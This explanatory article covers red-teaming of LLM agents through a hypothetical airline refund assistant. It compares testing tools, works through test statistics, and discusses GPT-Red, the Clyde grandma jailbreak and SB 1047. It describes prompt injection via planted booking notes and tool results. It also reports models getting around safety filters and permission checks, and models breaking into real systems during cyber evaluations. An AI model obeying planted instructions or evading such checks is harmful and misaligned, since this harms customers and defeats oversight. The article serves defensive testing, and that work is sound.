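Microsoft distinguishes three levels of visibility for RAMPART. The connection may return only the text of the reply, the text and the tool calls, or both along with side effects such as network requests. If it returns only text, RAMPART's check for a forbidden tool call always reports that it detected nothing. Microsoft warns engineers not to read an empty list of tool calls as proof that nothing happened, because it means "no observations."

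A judge that saw only the airline assistant's text could miss real thefts and record ones that never happened. It would record a pass if the assistant sent the money and then apologized for being unable to help, and a theft if the assistant announced a $400 refund without calling the tool. The false promise is also a failure, but the airline would fix it differently.

Software with the right connection can find the missing ownership check in the refund tool, a kind of flaw security engineers call "broken object-level authorization." Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends a set of probes for it. To use them, the airline needs two test passengers, each with a booking, and a copy of the refund tool connected to a fake payment system.

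### Six tools compared

The table compares six free tools. Most of the licenses and release dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory that invites vendors to apply for coverage. Its data was taken from the code-sharing site GitHub on November 9. The garak version comes from NVIDIA's page, and the details on RAMPART come from Microsoft's documentation and its *RAMPART* download page. Companies can use and modify the software commercially under both licenses in the table, MIT and Apache 2.0.

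| Tool and owner | What it tests | Who it is for | License | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo (OpenAI) | Models and whole applications | Developers who want tests to run with each release | MIT | Version 0.125.1, October 2026 |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Mainly models, but also applications it can reach over a network | People who want a broad scan and can use a command line | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.18.0, which followed 0.17.1 in October 2026 |
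| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Model behavior over several turns, including images and audio | Security specialists who write Python | MIT | Version 1.1.0, September 2026 |
| RAMPART (Microsoft) | Agents with their tools and data | Engineers who are building the agent | MIT | Version 0.1.0, the only release since its launch in May 2026 |
| AgentDojo (ETH Zurich) | Prompt injection attacks and defenses on agents in a research benchmark | Researchers | MIT | Version 0.1.35, October 2025; last code change June 2026 |
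| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Models and agents, with tests that the user supplies | Evaluators who write code | MIT | Version 0.3.288, November 2026 |

Microsoft built RAMPART on top of PyRIT, so the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft intends PyRIT for security researchers who attack a finished system from outside, and RAMPART for engineers who test the system while they build it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that PyRIT doesn't run agents or call tools itself, and doesn't check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. With PyRIT alone, a tester could talk the airline's assistant into attempting a forbidden refund, but would have to check separately whether the payment went through. Microsoft also sells managed, PyRIT-based testing of agents through its Foundry cloud platform (Microsoft, 2025).

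Judging by its features, RAMPART fits the airline's problem best, since it can check tool calls and plant text in the data an agent reads. It is also the least mature of the six. So far it comes with one type of attack, indirect prompt injection, and the airline's engineers would have to write the code to connect it to the assistant.

AgentDojo and Inspect suit other purposes. AgentDojo could help the airline choose between two defenses against injection, but its results come from the benchmark's own tasks and tools. Inspect has a single interface for many kinds of AI system. CSET uses it as the standard example of a harness because red teams must supply their own test data and write code for custom tests.

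Promptfoo is probably the easiest tool for a small team to start with. Its scanner runs on the team's own machine but requests attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, so the airline should first find out which details of its assistant leave its network. This matters more now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, because OpenAI supplies models to some of Promptfoo's users and competes with the suppliers of others. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the company also offers a managed testing service for enterprise customers.

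Of the 23 resources in CSET's survey, 18 could run tests on a target directly and five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET found them through contacts in the red-teaming community, so they aren't a random sample. The survey still shows how much a tool's interface affects who can test. Tools with a graphical interface suit people who don't write code, but they may be rigid. Python libraries can do almost anything but require programming skills. An experienced refund clerk would need an engineer's help to use most of the six tools above.

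CSET also compared the tools' output. A full log preserves every probe and reply, but people struggle to read thousands of them. An attack success rate is easy to present, but it doesn't show which attacks worked or let anyone check the judge. The airline should keep the logs even if managers only want the percentage.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the software sends 1,000 probes and the judge finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

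(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

For 1,000 probes, the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 similar attempts could expect about three to succeed. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the airline would need about 30,000 probes without a failure.

Tests with few runs prove far less. In an example in RAMPART's documentation, Microsoft runs a test three times and passes the agent if at least 80% of the runs are safe. All three must therefore be safe, because two out of three is only 67%. Yet three safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. With the planted note that triggers a refund in 2% of tries, the agent would pass this test 94% of the time.

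The 80% threshold is also a problem, and more runs wouldn't fix it. An assistant that paid a thief in 200 of 1,000 runs would still pass. Engineers can change both the number of runs and the threshold, and 80% may be reasonable for testing whether the assistant is polite. But when the test is for stolen refunds, the airline should investigate even a single failure.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent. By default, Garak generates five replies to each prompt, so 1,000 replies may come from only 200 prompts. If the five replies to a prompt nearly always succeed or fail together, the airline has the equivalent of 200 tests, and the bound rises to about 1.5%. The turns of an adaptive search depend on each other even more, so 50 conversations of 20 turns each are closer to 50 tests than to 1,000.

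The probes must also represent the attacks that concern the airline. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue that the attack success rate for a bank's chatbot can be misleading if the probes have nothing to do with banking. They propose one rate for probes that fit the application and another for probes that don't. Similarly, refusing 1,000 requests for malware is no evidence that an airline's assistant handles refunds correctly. Srivastava and colleagues add that the rate changes from session to session, so a single run is a poor basis for comparing two applications.

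Even 30,000 suitable, independent probes wouldn't give a bound for an attacker who adapts. The calculation describes an average over one population of probes, and a thief who studies the replies doesn't choose at random from that population. She needs only one wording that works, which she can then use on every booking she knows.

### When the judge is wrong

These figures are all for a judge that makes no mistakes. The airline can come close to that for some harms. For example, a few lines of code can check whether money went to the wrong card by comparing the card in the refund tool's log with the card on the ticket. But a person or a model has to decide whether the assistant promised something the policy doesn't provide, because that depends on what the assistant's words mean.

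More than half of the testing tools in CSET's survey used AI judges. None had explicit support for human scoring within the test, and CSET found no discussion of the judges' reliability in any of the documentation. A small error rate can badly distort the results when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 probes cause a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of the real failures but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. It would flag 67 replies, 49 of them harmless.

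| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless reply | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The software reports an attack success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 18 of the 67 flagged replies (about 27%) are real failures. A person can sort through 67 replies in an hour or two, so the airline can manage the false alarms. The two missed failures are harder to deal with because they are among the 933 replies that nobody plans to read.

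The errors also affect comparisons. If the airline fixes all 20 failures and reruns the test, the judge will wrongly flag 5% of 1,000 harmless replies, which is 50. The reported rate will fall from 6.7% to 5%, and a manager could conclude that a complete repair had removed only a quarter of the problem.

If the airline knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the measured failure rate. The share of replies that the judge flags, *q*, is 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true failure rate. Solving for *p* gives (*q* − 0.05)/0.85, so a *q* of 0.067 gives the true rate of 2%. This corrects only the overall rate, so someone still has to read the flagged replies to learn which are real failures.

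False alarms do more damage in an adaptive search because the first one stops the loop, even if the attacker hasn't found a real failure. If the judge independently has a 5% chance of flagging each harmless reply, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The attacker also keeps revising its probes until the judge reports a failure, so it can find probes that lead to judging errors instead of ones that make the assistant fail.

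Measuring the judge means comparing its verdicts with labels that people have checked. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes reports that do this for the tool's own detectors. They give precision (the share of flagged replies that are real failures), recall (the share of real failures that the detector catches) and F1, which combines the two. They can also include confidence intervals. These reports fill part of the gap that CSET found. However, precision depends heavily on how common failures are in the labeled data. The judge in the example has a precision of 27% on the airline's probes, but it would have a precision of about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless replies.

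A well-regarded tool still needs this measurement. According to the Wikipedia article *Garak (software)*, a 2024 review by Fujitsu Research described garak as the leading scanner of its kind. Even if the review was right, the airline would need to know how well the detectors work on conversations about refunds. It could have two experienced clerks label a few hundred replies, including plenty that the judge passed, and compare their labels with the judge's.

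One judge is also unlikely to be enough. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that indirect injection was hard for earlier automated methods because an injected instruction can aim at anything the user doesn't want, even a reply in the wrong language, so no single judge covers all the goals. The airline needs one rule for stolen refunds, another for leaked bookings, and something quite different for the passenger who is running out of insulin.

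### Agents that run the tests

With the tools described so far, the tester still has to choose the attacks, connect the target and read the results. In 2026 two companies described AI systems that do much of this work. Both companies sell AI testing and reported on their own systems.

The tester tells Dreadnode's agent in plain language what to look for. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks and writes the report. Dheekonda and colleagues tried it on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, with 68 goals in two categories, harmful content and bias. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code. According to Agent Security Index, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November.

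The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%, which doesn't fit its count of outcomes. It classes 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals, which makes the success rate about 60%, or 62% with the partial ones. The 85% matches the paper's 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, the other 152 findings appear to be refusals, and the paper rates the same number of findings as low in severity. The paper also gives each of the three attack methods a success rate between 96% and 100%. Those rates can't average 85% unless they count something else, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

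The judge adds more uncertainty. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results, so an error in its criteria for success could affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can overrate severity, for instance by scoring a reply full of safety disclaimers as a complete jailbreak. Their software lets a person overrule the judge and then recalculates the totals.

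Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle to cut the work "from weeks to hours", but their study included no experts doing the same job by hand. They say, based on their company's experience, that a full assessment would take days. The saving in programming time is easy to believe. But the target was a bare model with no tools or private data, so the three hours don't include connecting to an application like the airline's and deciding what counts as a failure there.

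OpenAI's system came closer to testing an application. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures such as successful prompt injections, and rewarded the defending models for resisting while still completing their tasks. Each training scenario had its own threat model, which specified what counted as success and what the attacker controlled, such as part of a web page or the body of an email.

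OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that the company Andon Labs had built. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. When it used the resulting attack on the real agent, it achieved all three goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

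The test covered only one machine, which OpenAI chose. An outsider would have had no simulation to practice on and might not have seen the tool calls, but an application's own developers can arrange both, so the method could work well for the airline's testers. OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with its general-purpose GPT-5.5 model on ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used less text, which suggests that training a model specifically to attack helps beyond general ability.

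OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model, so the figure mostly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. It also excludes indirect injections, such as a stranger's note in a booking record. Even with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

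## The case for giving the tools to every developer

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for its own use, so the airline has to test its assistant with software that anyone can get. Ian Webster, who co-founded Promptfoo, thinks such software should be free and open to every developer who builds on a model. He made the case in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (2024), a podcast conversation with Anjney Midha published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Both men had money at stake, since Webster's company sold testing and Midha was a general partner at a16z, which had just led a $5 million investment in Promptfoo. But their argument also came from their work together on a chatbot, parts of which went wrong in public.

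### A chatbot called Clyde

In March 2023 the chat service Discord (2023) announced that Clyde, its helper bot, would start using OpenAI's technology to hold conversations. Webster led the project, which let users type "@Clyde" in a group chat to ask a question or get a playlist.

Webster's team first tested Clyde by chatting with it and judging whether the replies felt right, which he calls a vibe check. He thinks this gets a product about halfway. The team then collected the checks that colleagues made most often and wrote software to run them automatically. Many of these evaluations covered tone and style. The model kept offering its assistance as an AI chatbot, which didn't suit a conversation among friends, and he remembers running lots of tests just to make it type in lowercase.

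Discord turned to red-teaming later, after users tricked its chatbot, Clyde. OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in a public incident database, reports that in April 2023 users got Clyde to give instructions for making napalm, methamphetamine and malware by disguising the request as a story about a fondly remembered grandmother. Webster says the episode made Discord rethink its approach to safety. He now sees other companies move from vibes to evaluations to red-teaming in the same order. Promptfoo began as a tool he wrote for side projects and then used on Clyde.

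Webster likes to say that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance would happen hundreds of times at Discord. That would take hundreds of millions of chances, and retellings describe an audience of about that size for Clyde. In *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), published by Insight Partners, another Promptfoo investor, Webster recalls shipping AI to 200 million users. According to the summary of a later a16z podcast, *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines*, 200 million people systematically dismantled his agent.

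Accounts from 2023 describe a smaller rollout. Discord launched Clyde as an experiment in "a limited number of servers" (Discord's word for communities), when the whole service had 150 million monthly users, according to TechRadar's *Discord is reinventing its mascot Clyde as an OpenAI AI chatbot*. When Discord announced that it would shut the bot down by December 1, Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023) reported that some users complained they had never gotten access. In the conversation with Midha, Webster also spoke of "millions of users", which is enough to support his point. If 3 million people each send 100 messages, that makes 300 million messages, and a one-in-a-million failure happens about 300 times.

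The same arithmetic limits what testing before launch can achieve. Midha recalls that on the night before Clyde's launch, Discord's legal team sent him a screenshot of the bot saying something rude, and the launch slipped by a couple of days. Webster thinks the lawyers would have been more reassured to hear that the team had run 1,000 probes, measured the risk at 5% and reduced it to 0.01%. But 1,000 probes can't measure a rate of 0.01%, because a single failure among them is already 0.1%. Even a true rate of 0.01% would mean 30,000 failures in those 300 million messages. Webster also says a company should filter outputs and record failures once the product is live, and at Discord's scale these measures matter more than the probes.

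### Why the laboratories can't do it for everyone

Webster's central claim is that AI incidents are most likely to start where a model connects to an application, because engineers decide there what the model can reach. He describes three common mistakes. Companies give agents tools without proper access control, which he has seen even at large public companies. They trust text from a database or the internet even though an attacker may have written it. They also release products that do far more than their job. For example, an Amazon bot meant to answer questions about reviews would also do homework. The airline's refund tool lacks proper access control, and the airline's booking notes are easy to trust even though an attacker may have written them.

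The model's developer can't find these mistakes because it never sees the refund tool. Webster expects the laboratories to reduce the problems in the models themselves, but he thinks they "will never be able to touch" a class of application problems. This is slightly too strong, since OpenAI's GPT-Red did break another company's vending machine agent, but no laboratory will do this for every company that rents its model.

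In 2024 Webster guessed that about five laboratories had specialist red teams, while everyone else was "left in the dark". The guess leaves out software companies such as Microsoft, whose red team was by then mostly testing applications. An airline is unlikely to have either kind of team.

Testers also need to know how much risk the owner will accept. Discord accepted some bad replies so that its users could have fun, but Webster would set the limit far lower for a bank or an airline. He says the companies he works with care about whether a support agent will give away money, mention competitors or agree to contracts the company can't keep. One client, similar to a travel agent, had to make sure its chatbot wouldn't help anyone arrange sex tourism. A general test of the model would hardly cover these risks.

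He concludes that the people who build an application must be able to test it themselves, with free, open-source tools that run on their own machines. At Discord, he didn't want to go through finance and procurement to run a couple of tests. He compares evaluation software with the free frameworks that programmers use to check small pieces of code, which nobody expects to pay for. He also wants openness for accountability. If a few laboratories do all the safety research in private, including research on existential risk, outsiders can't check it. Attackers can also download open tools.

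Midha asked whether smarter models would make this testing unnecessary. Webster expects security incidents to increase even as models improve, because companies will give them access to more sensitive information. That is plausible, but some of his own experience is evidence against it. He says Discord solved many of Clyde's safety problems by moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4's better reasoning also made it vulnerable to new jailbreaks. The grandma jailbreak was largely a failure of the model, since hardly any application should explain how to make napalm. OpenAI was better placed than Discord to fix it, and a fix in the model could have protected every other customer too. Clyde's history supports testing both models and applications more than it supports Webster's emphasis on applications.

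### Over 30% of scans

Midha said Webster had told him that more than 30% of Promptfoo's scans had found a critical vulnerability. Webster explained that "critical" covered both agents whose tools let users gain privileges they shouldn't have and seriously harmful content, such as material involving child exploitation or sexual violence.

The figure counts scans, so an application scanned several times is counted several times. Suppose ten teams use the tool on one application each. Nine of the applications are sound, and their teams scan them once. The tenth has a critical flaw, and its team scans it four times before fixing it. Then 4 of the 13 scans, or 31%, find a critical flaw, although only one application in ten has one.

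False alarms could produce a similar number, because a single flagged reply is enough to make a scan count. If a scan sends 1,000 probes and the judge has an independent 0.04% chance of marking each harmless reply as critical, about 33% of scans of safe applications (1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰) will report a critical flaw. Webster didn't say how many scans he had counted, over what period, or whether anyone had confirmed the findings.

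Promptfoo's users also chose to run it, so even an accurate count of their scans couldn't give a general rate. They may already suspect a problem, or they may be more careful than most developers, so the rate among all applications could be lower or higher. Some were presumably scanning unfinished products. Promptfoo also sells testing, so it benefits from an alarming number.

The two kinds of critical flaw also have different causes. If a tool gives a user too much access, the application's engineers made the mistake. Model developers train their models to refuse to produce sexual content involving children, so when it appears, the model has failed as well. Without a breakdown by kind of flaw, the 30% can't support Webster's claim that the serious flaws are mostly in applications.

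### What happened at Air Canada

When Midha asked which real incidents might have been avoided if people had paid more attention to applications, Webster gave two from memory. Someone had talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for about a dollar, and a customer of a Canadian airline had been "able to negotiate a legally binding refund" from its chatbot.

The airline story is a poor summary of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied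 for the reduced fare on November 17. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

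Moffatt asked the chatbot an ordinary question and believed the answer. He didn't negotiate with it or attack it. The refund became binding 15 months later, when the tribunal ordered it. The case may not involve generative AI, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Air Canada could have caught the error by asking the chatbot the most common questions about fares and comparing its answers with the policy pages. The case is good evidence that a company has to test its own application, since no model developer knows Air Canada's bereavement policy, but it doesn't show a need for adversarial testing. The dealership case supports red-teaming better, because somebody set out to trick the chatbot.

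### The fight over SB 1047

The conversation took place while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to test for the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

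Webster thought the bill addressed the wrong problem, because the flaws that people were actually exploiting came from careless access and untrusted data. He also called it dangerous because it drew attention to hypothetical disasters while the people building applications had no idea how to secure them. Midha objected that it would impose one "blanket threshold" on everyone, when a meme generator and a banking app need different ones. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the bill, because its duties fell on those who trained or heavily modified very large models, and it set no acceptable rate of rude replies or mistaken refunds for anybody.

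The two men had a stronger case on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Webster expected the bill's liability provisions to deter people from publishing them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, similarly called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Wiener answered that the bill exempted modifications costing less than $10 million and limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* found some of the criticism out of date but agreed that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large models.

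Critics of the bill also had commercial reasons to oppose it. An interviewer for Lawfare named a16z among the groups that had opposed or questioned it. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

Webster's experience supports the claim that applications need testing, but it doesn't follow that governments shouldn't regulate models. Airlines have to inspect their aircraft, and manufacturers still need certification. Webster needs another premise to reach his conclusion, and he suggests several.

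Webster estimates that an incident caused by an application's design is more than a thousand times as likely as the hypothetical ones that come purely from a model. He gives no data for this, and expected harm also depends on how many people an incident would harm. If a catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than a leak of customer records but would harm a million times as many people, the expected number of victims is still a thousand times higher. Supporters of model testing are concerned about such cases. Webster also thinks existential risk probably deserves attention, provided the research happens in the open.

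He may be right to worry about attention, but his evidence is conversations with security officers and developers. A law for a handful of model developers needn't take up much of an airline's time. His best reason is the danger to open models, but it counts against particular rules, not against all regulation of models. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is a different kind of rule. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protects employees who report risks. Under such a law, the airline and Discord could still each decide how many bad replies to tolerate.

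*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) offers a more careful way to argue that governments should regulate applications. It separates releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. A rule about deployment could apply to a company that deploys a chatbot recklessly without restricting whoever published the underlying model. Webster's suggestion is similar, since he points to existing penalties for companies that handle customer data carelessly. But a criminal who downloads a model and runs it is also deploying it, and is unlikely to follow the rule.

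### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price was undisclosed and that the startup had raised $23.6 million. It had 23 employees, and more than 350,000 developers had used its software. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and continue to support models from many providers.

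OpenAI has kept to this so far. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, and its code is still under the MIT license. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo instead. But in *Promptfoo*, a review updated in November, Cankurt calls the open-source project's future unclear.

Promptfoo's code is free and runs locally, but it relies on a hosted service that limits free use. The free plan described in Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* allows 10,000 red-teaming probes a month, so the 30,000 that the airline needs for a bound of 0.01% would take three months or a paid plan. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* explains that the limits ensure fair access to the computing that Promptfoo provides, but they also apply to teams that supply their own models.

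Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists tests that can't run locally because they need the company's servers, including those for harmful content, indirect prompt injection and flaws like the airline's missing ownership check. Unless a developer supplies other access to a model, the servers also receive a description of the application, the developer's email address and, for grading, each probe and reply. An airline that wants complete isolation has to buy the on-premise version. These terms may have nothing to do with OpenAI, but they give developers less than Webster wanted for himself at Discord.

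In 2024 Promptfoo wrote that the big AI companies "don't always care about the same things as application developers". Webster told Midha that a few people with immense power are hard to hold accountable. Webster has since joined one of the big AI companies, where he and D'Angelo plan to integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers".

The purchase doesn't refute his argument. The airline needs to test its refund tool whoever owns Promptfoo, and OpenAI's money and research may give developers a better way to do it. But although Promptfoo is still open, it is no longer independent. OpenAI can now influence which attacks it generates and how it grades the replies, including replies from competitors' models. If OpenAI neglected the project, anyone could copy the code and keep developing it, but the copy wouldn't include the hosted service, which provides the test for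 the missing ownership check.

Switching tools might not solve the problem, since garak, PyRIT and RAMPART also belong to companies that sell AI technology, and AgentDojo and Inspect suit the airline's purpose less well. If the airline uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's, it should write its own grading rules and have its refund clerks check a sample of the verdicts for each model.

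## The case for testing the model first

The case for testing models first starts from the flaws that applications share when they use the same model. When the airline chooses a model, it takes on weaknesses that it can't train away. If the model tends to obey instructions planted in the text it reads, so will the airline's assistant, and so will a bank's or a hospital's assistant that uses the same model.

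Suppose 5,000 companies build on one model, and each has a 60% chance of finding and blocking a particular kind of prompt injection. About 2,000 products stay exposed, and the other 3,000 companies have each done the same work. If the developer finds the flaw before release and trains the model to resist it, all 5,000 products benefit, including those whose owners never test anything.

The argument is weaker where an application's own controls can contain the damage. If an airline's refund tool pays only the card used to buy the ticket, a model that is easily tricked costs the airline much less. Controls help less with a coding agent, which has to run commands and change files to be useful, or with an assistant that summarizes contracts, where one wrong sentence can do harm. The owners of such products depend more on the model.

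Webster has offered evidence for this view, although he considers the application's data, prompts and guardrails more important than the model. Discord solved many of Clyde's safety problems by moving to a stronger model, and Webster added in his a16z conversation that larger models generally do better in the red-team tests he sees.

### Dangers that need no downstream product

Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can open an account with a model's developer or download an open-weight model, without going through an airline's assistant. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack roughly thirty organizations. AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The coding tool is an application, but it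 came from the model's developer, so no airline or bank could have caught the problem by testing its own product.

Few companies could test for such dangers anyway. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces testing agreements with that center and the UK's AI Security Institute. The company argues that testing for national security risks must involve governments, because these institutes and the agencies they work with have expertise that companies lack. Microsoft gains credibility from such agreements, but it is probably right about the expertise, since some of what testers need to know about weapons is secret.

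An institute with a few hundred staff can examine the handful of frontier models, but not every product built on them. The same practical argument supports regulating models, as SB 1047 would have done, because a government can supervise a few large developers more easily than thousands of their customers. Testing before release also matters for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

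### What a system card covers

Developers often publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a recent example. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos blocks fewer tasks and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, though the card includes several unflattering results.

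| Part of the testing | What testers look for | One result | Does the model act as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Help with chemical or biological weapons, skill at exploiting software flaws, ability to speed up AI research | The model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one | In some tests |
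| Misuse | Compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones | It gave bad replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | In tests of malicious coding and computer use, but not in ordinary chat tests |
| Prompt injection | Obedience to instructions planted in what the model reads | It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection | Yes |
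| The model's own conduct | Deceiving users, ignoring limits, evading oversight | In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, it got around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task | Often |

The testers choose a version of the model to suit the question. To measure capability, they use Mythos or a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, because if Fable refused, they would learn only that its safeguards work. They also tested the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests, so some of the safety reported in the model's system card comes from an application.

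The main test of conduct is an automated audit in simulated situations. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks later, had roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had broadened its testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents. An impossible task tests honesty well because a model can appear to succeed only by cheating or lying.

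Anthropic ran most of the September 1 card's evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some. The terms for outsiders can be narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It had access for 10 business days and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. It let Anthropic review and edit its summary, then approved the final text. METR assessed whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but not whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend.

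Anthropic's November card for the next versions keeps the same main parts, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews one by one.

### When a model test contains an agent

In much of this testing, the model has tools, so testers do more than type questions to a bare model. Even so, the setup may not match any real product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it adds to the same model in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

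A test of this kind can also fail in the way an application does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. As is standard in such evaluations, they ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

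Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The models' judgment and the test environment were both at fault. The environment had tools and permissions, like any other agent application, but it didn't block outside connections. An engineer could have found this gap by trying to open a public web page from inside the simulation.

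Even when a model-level test includes an agent, the tester chooses the tools, documents and simulated users, and those tools don't include the airline's refund tool.

### Training a model against GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which beat the office vending machine, provides some of the best evidence that one repair can protect many products. OpenAI uses it mainly to make its other models more resistant to prompt injection, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve against each other.

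In each round, the software picks a task for a defender, such as answering email, and one place where the attacker may write. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it before submitting it. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the threat model, for instance by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender then does its task with the attack in place. Training adjusts both models based on how they did, so an attack that defenders have learned to resist stops earning rewards.

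The attacker could usually alter only one tool result or a few unimportant files, much like a stranger who writes in the airline's booking notes. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the same stage of training for its recent commercial models.

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee good training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a big collection may contain one attack repeated many times. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks, so OpenAI added defenders with different strengths.

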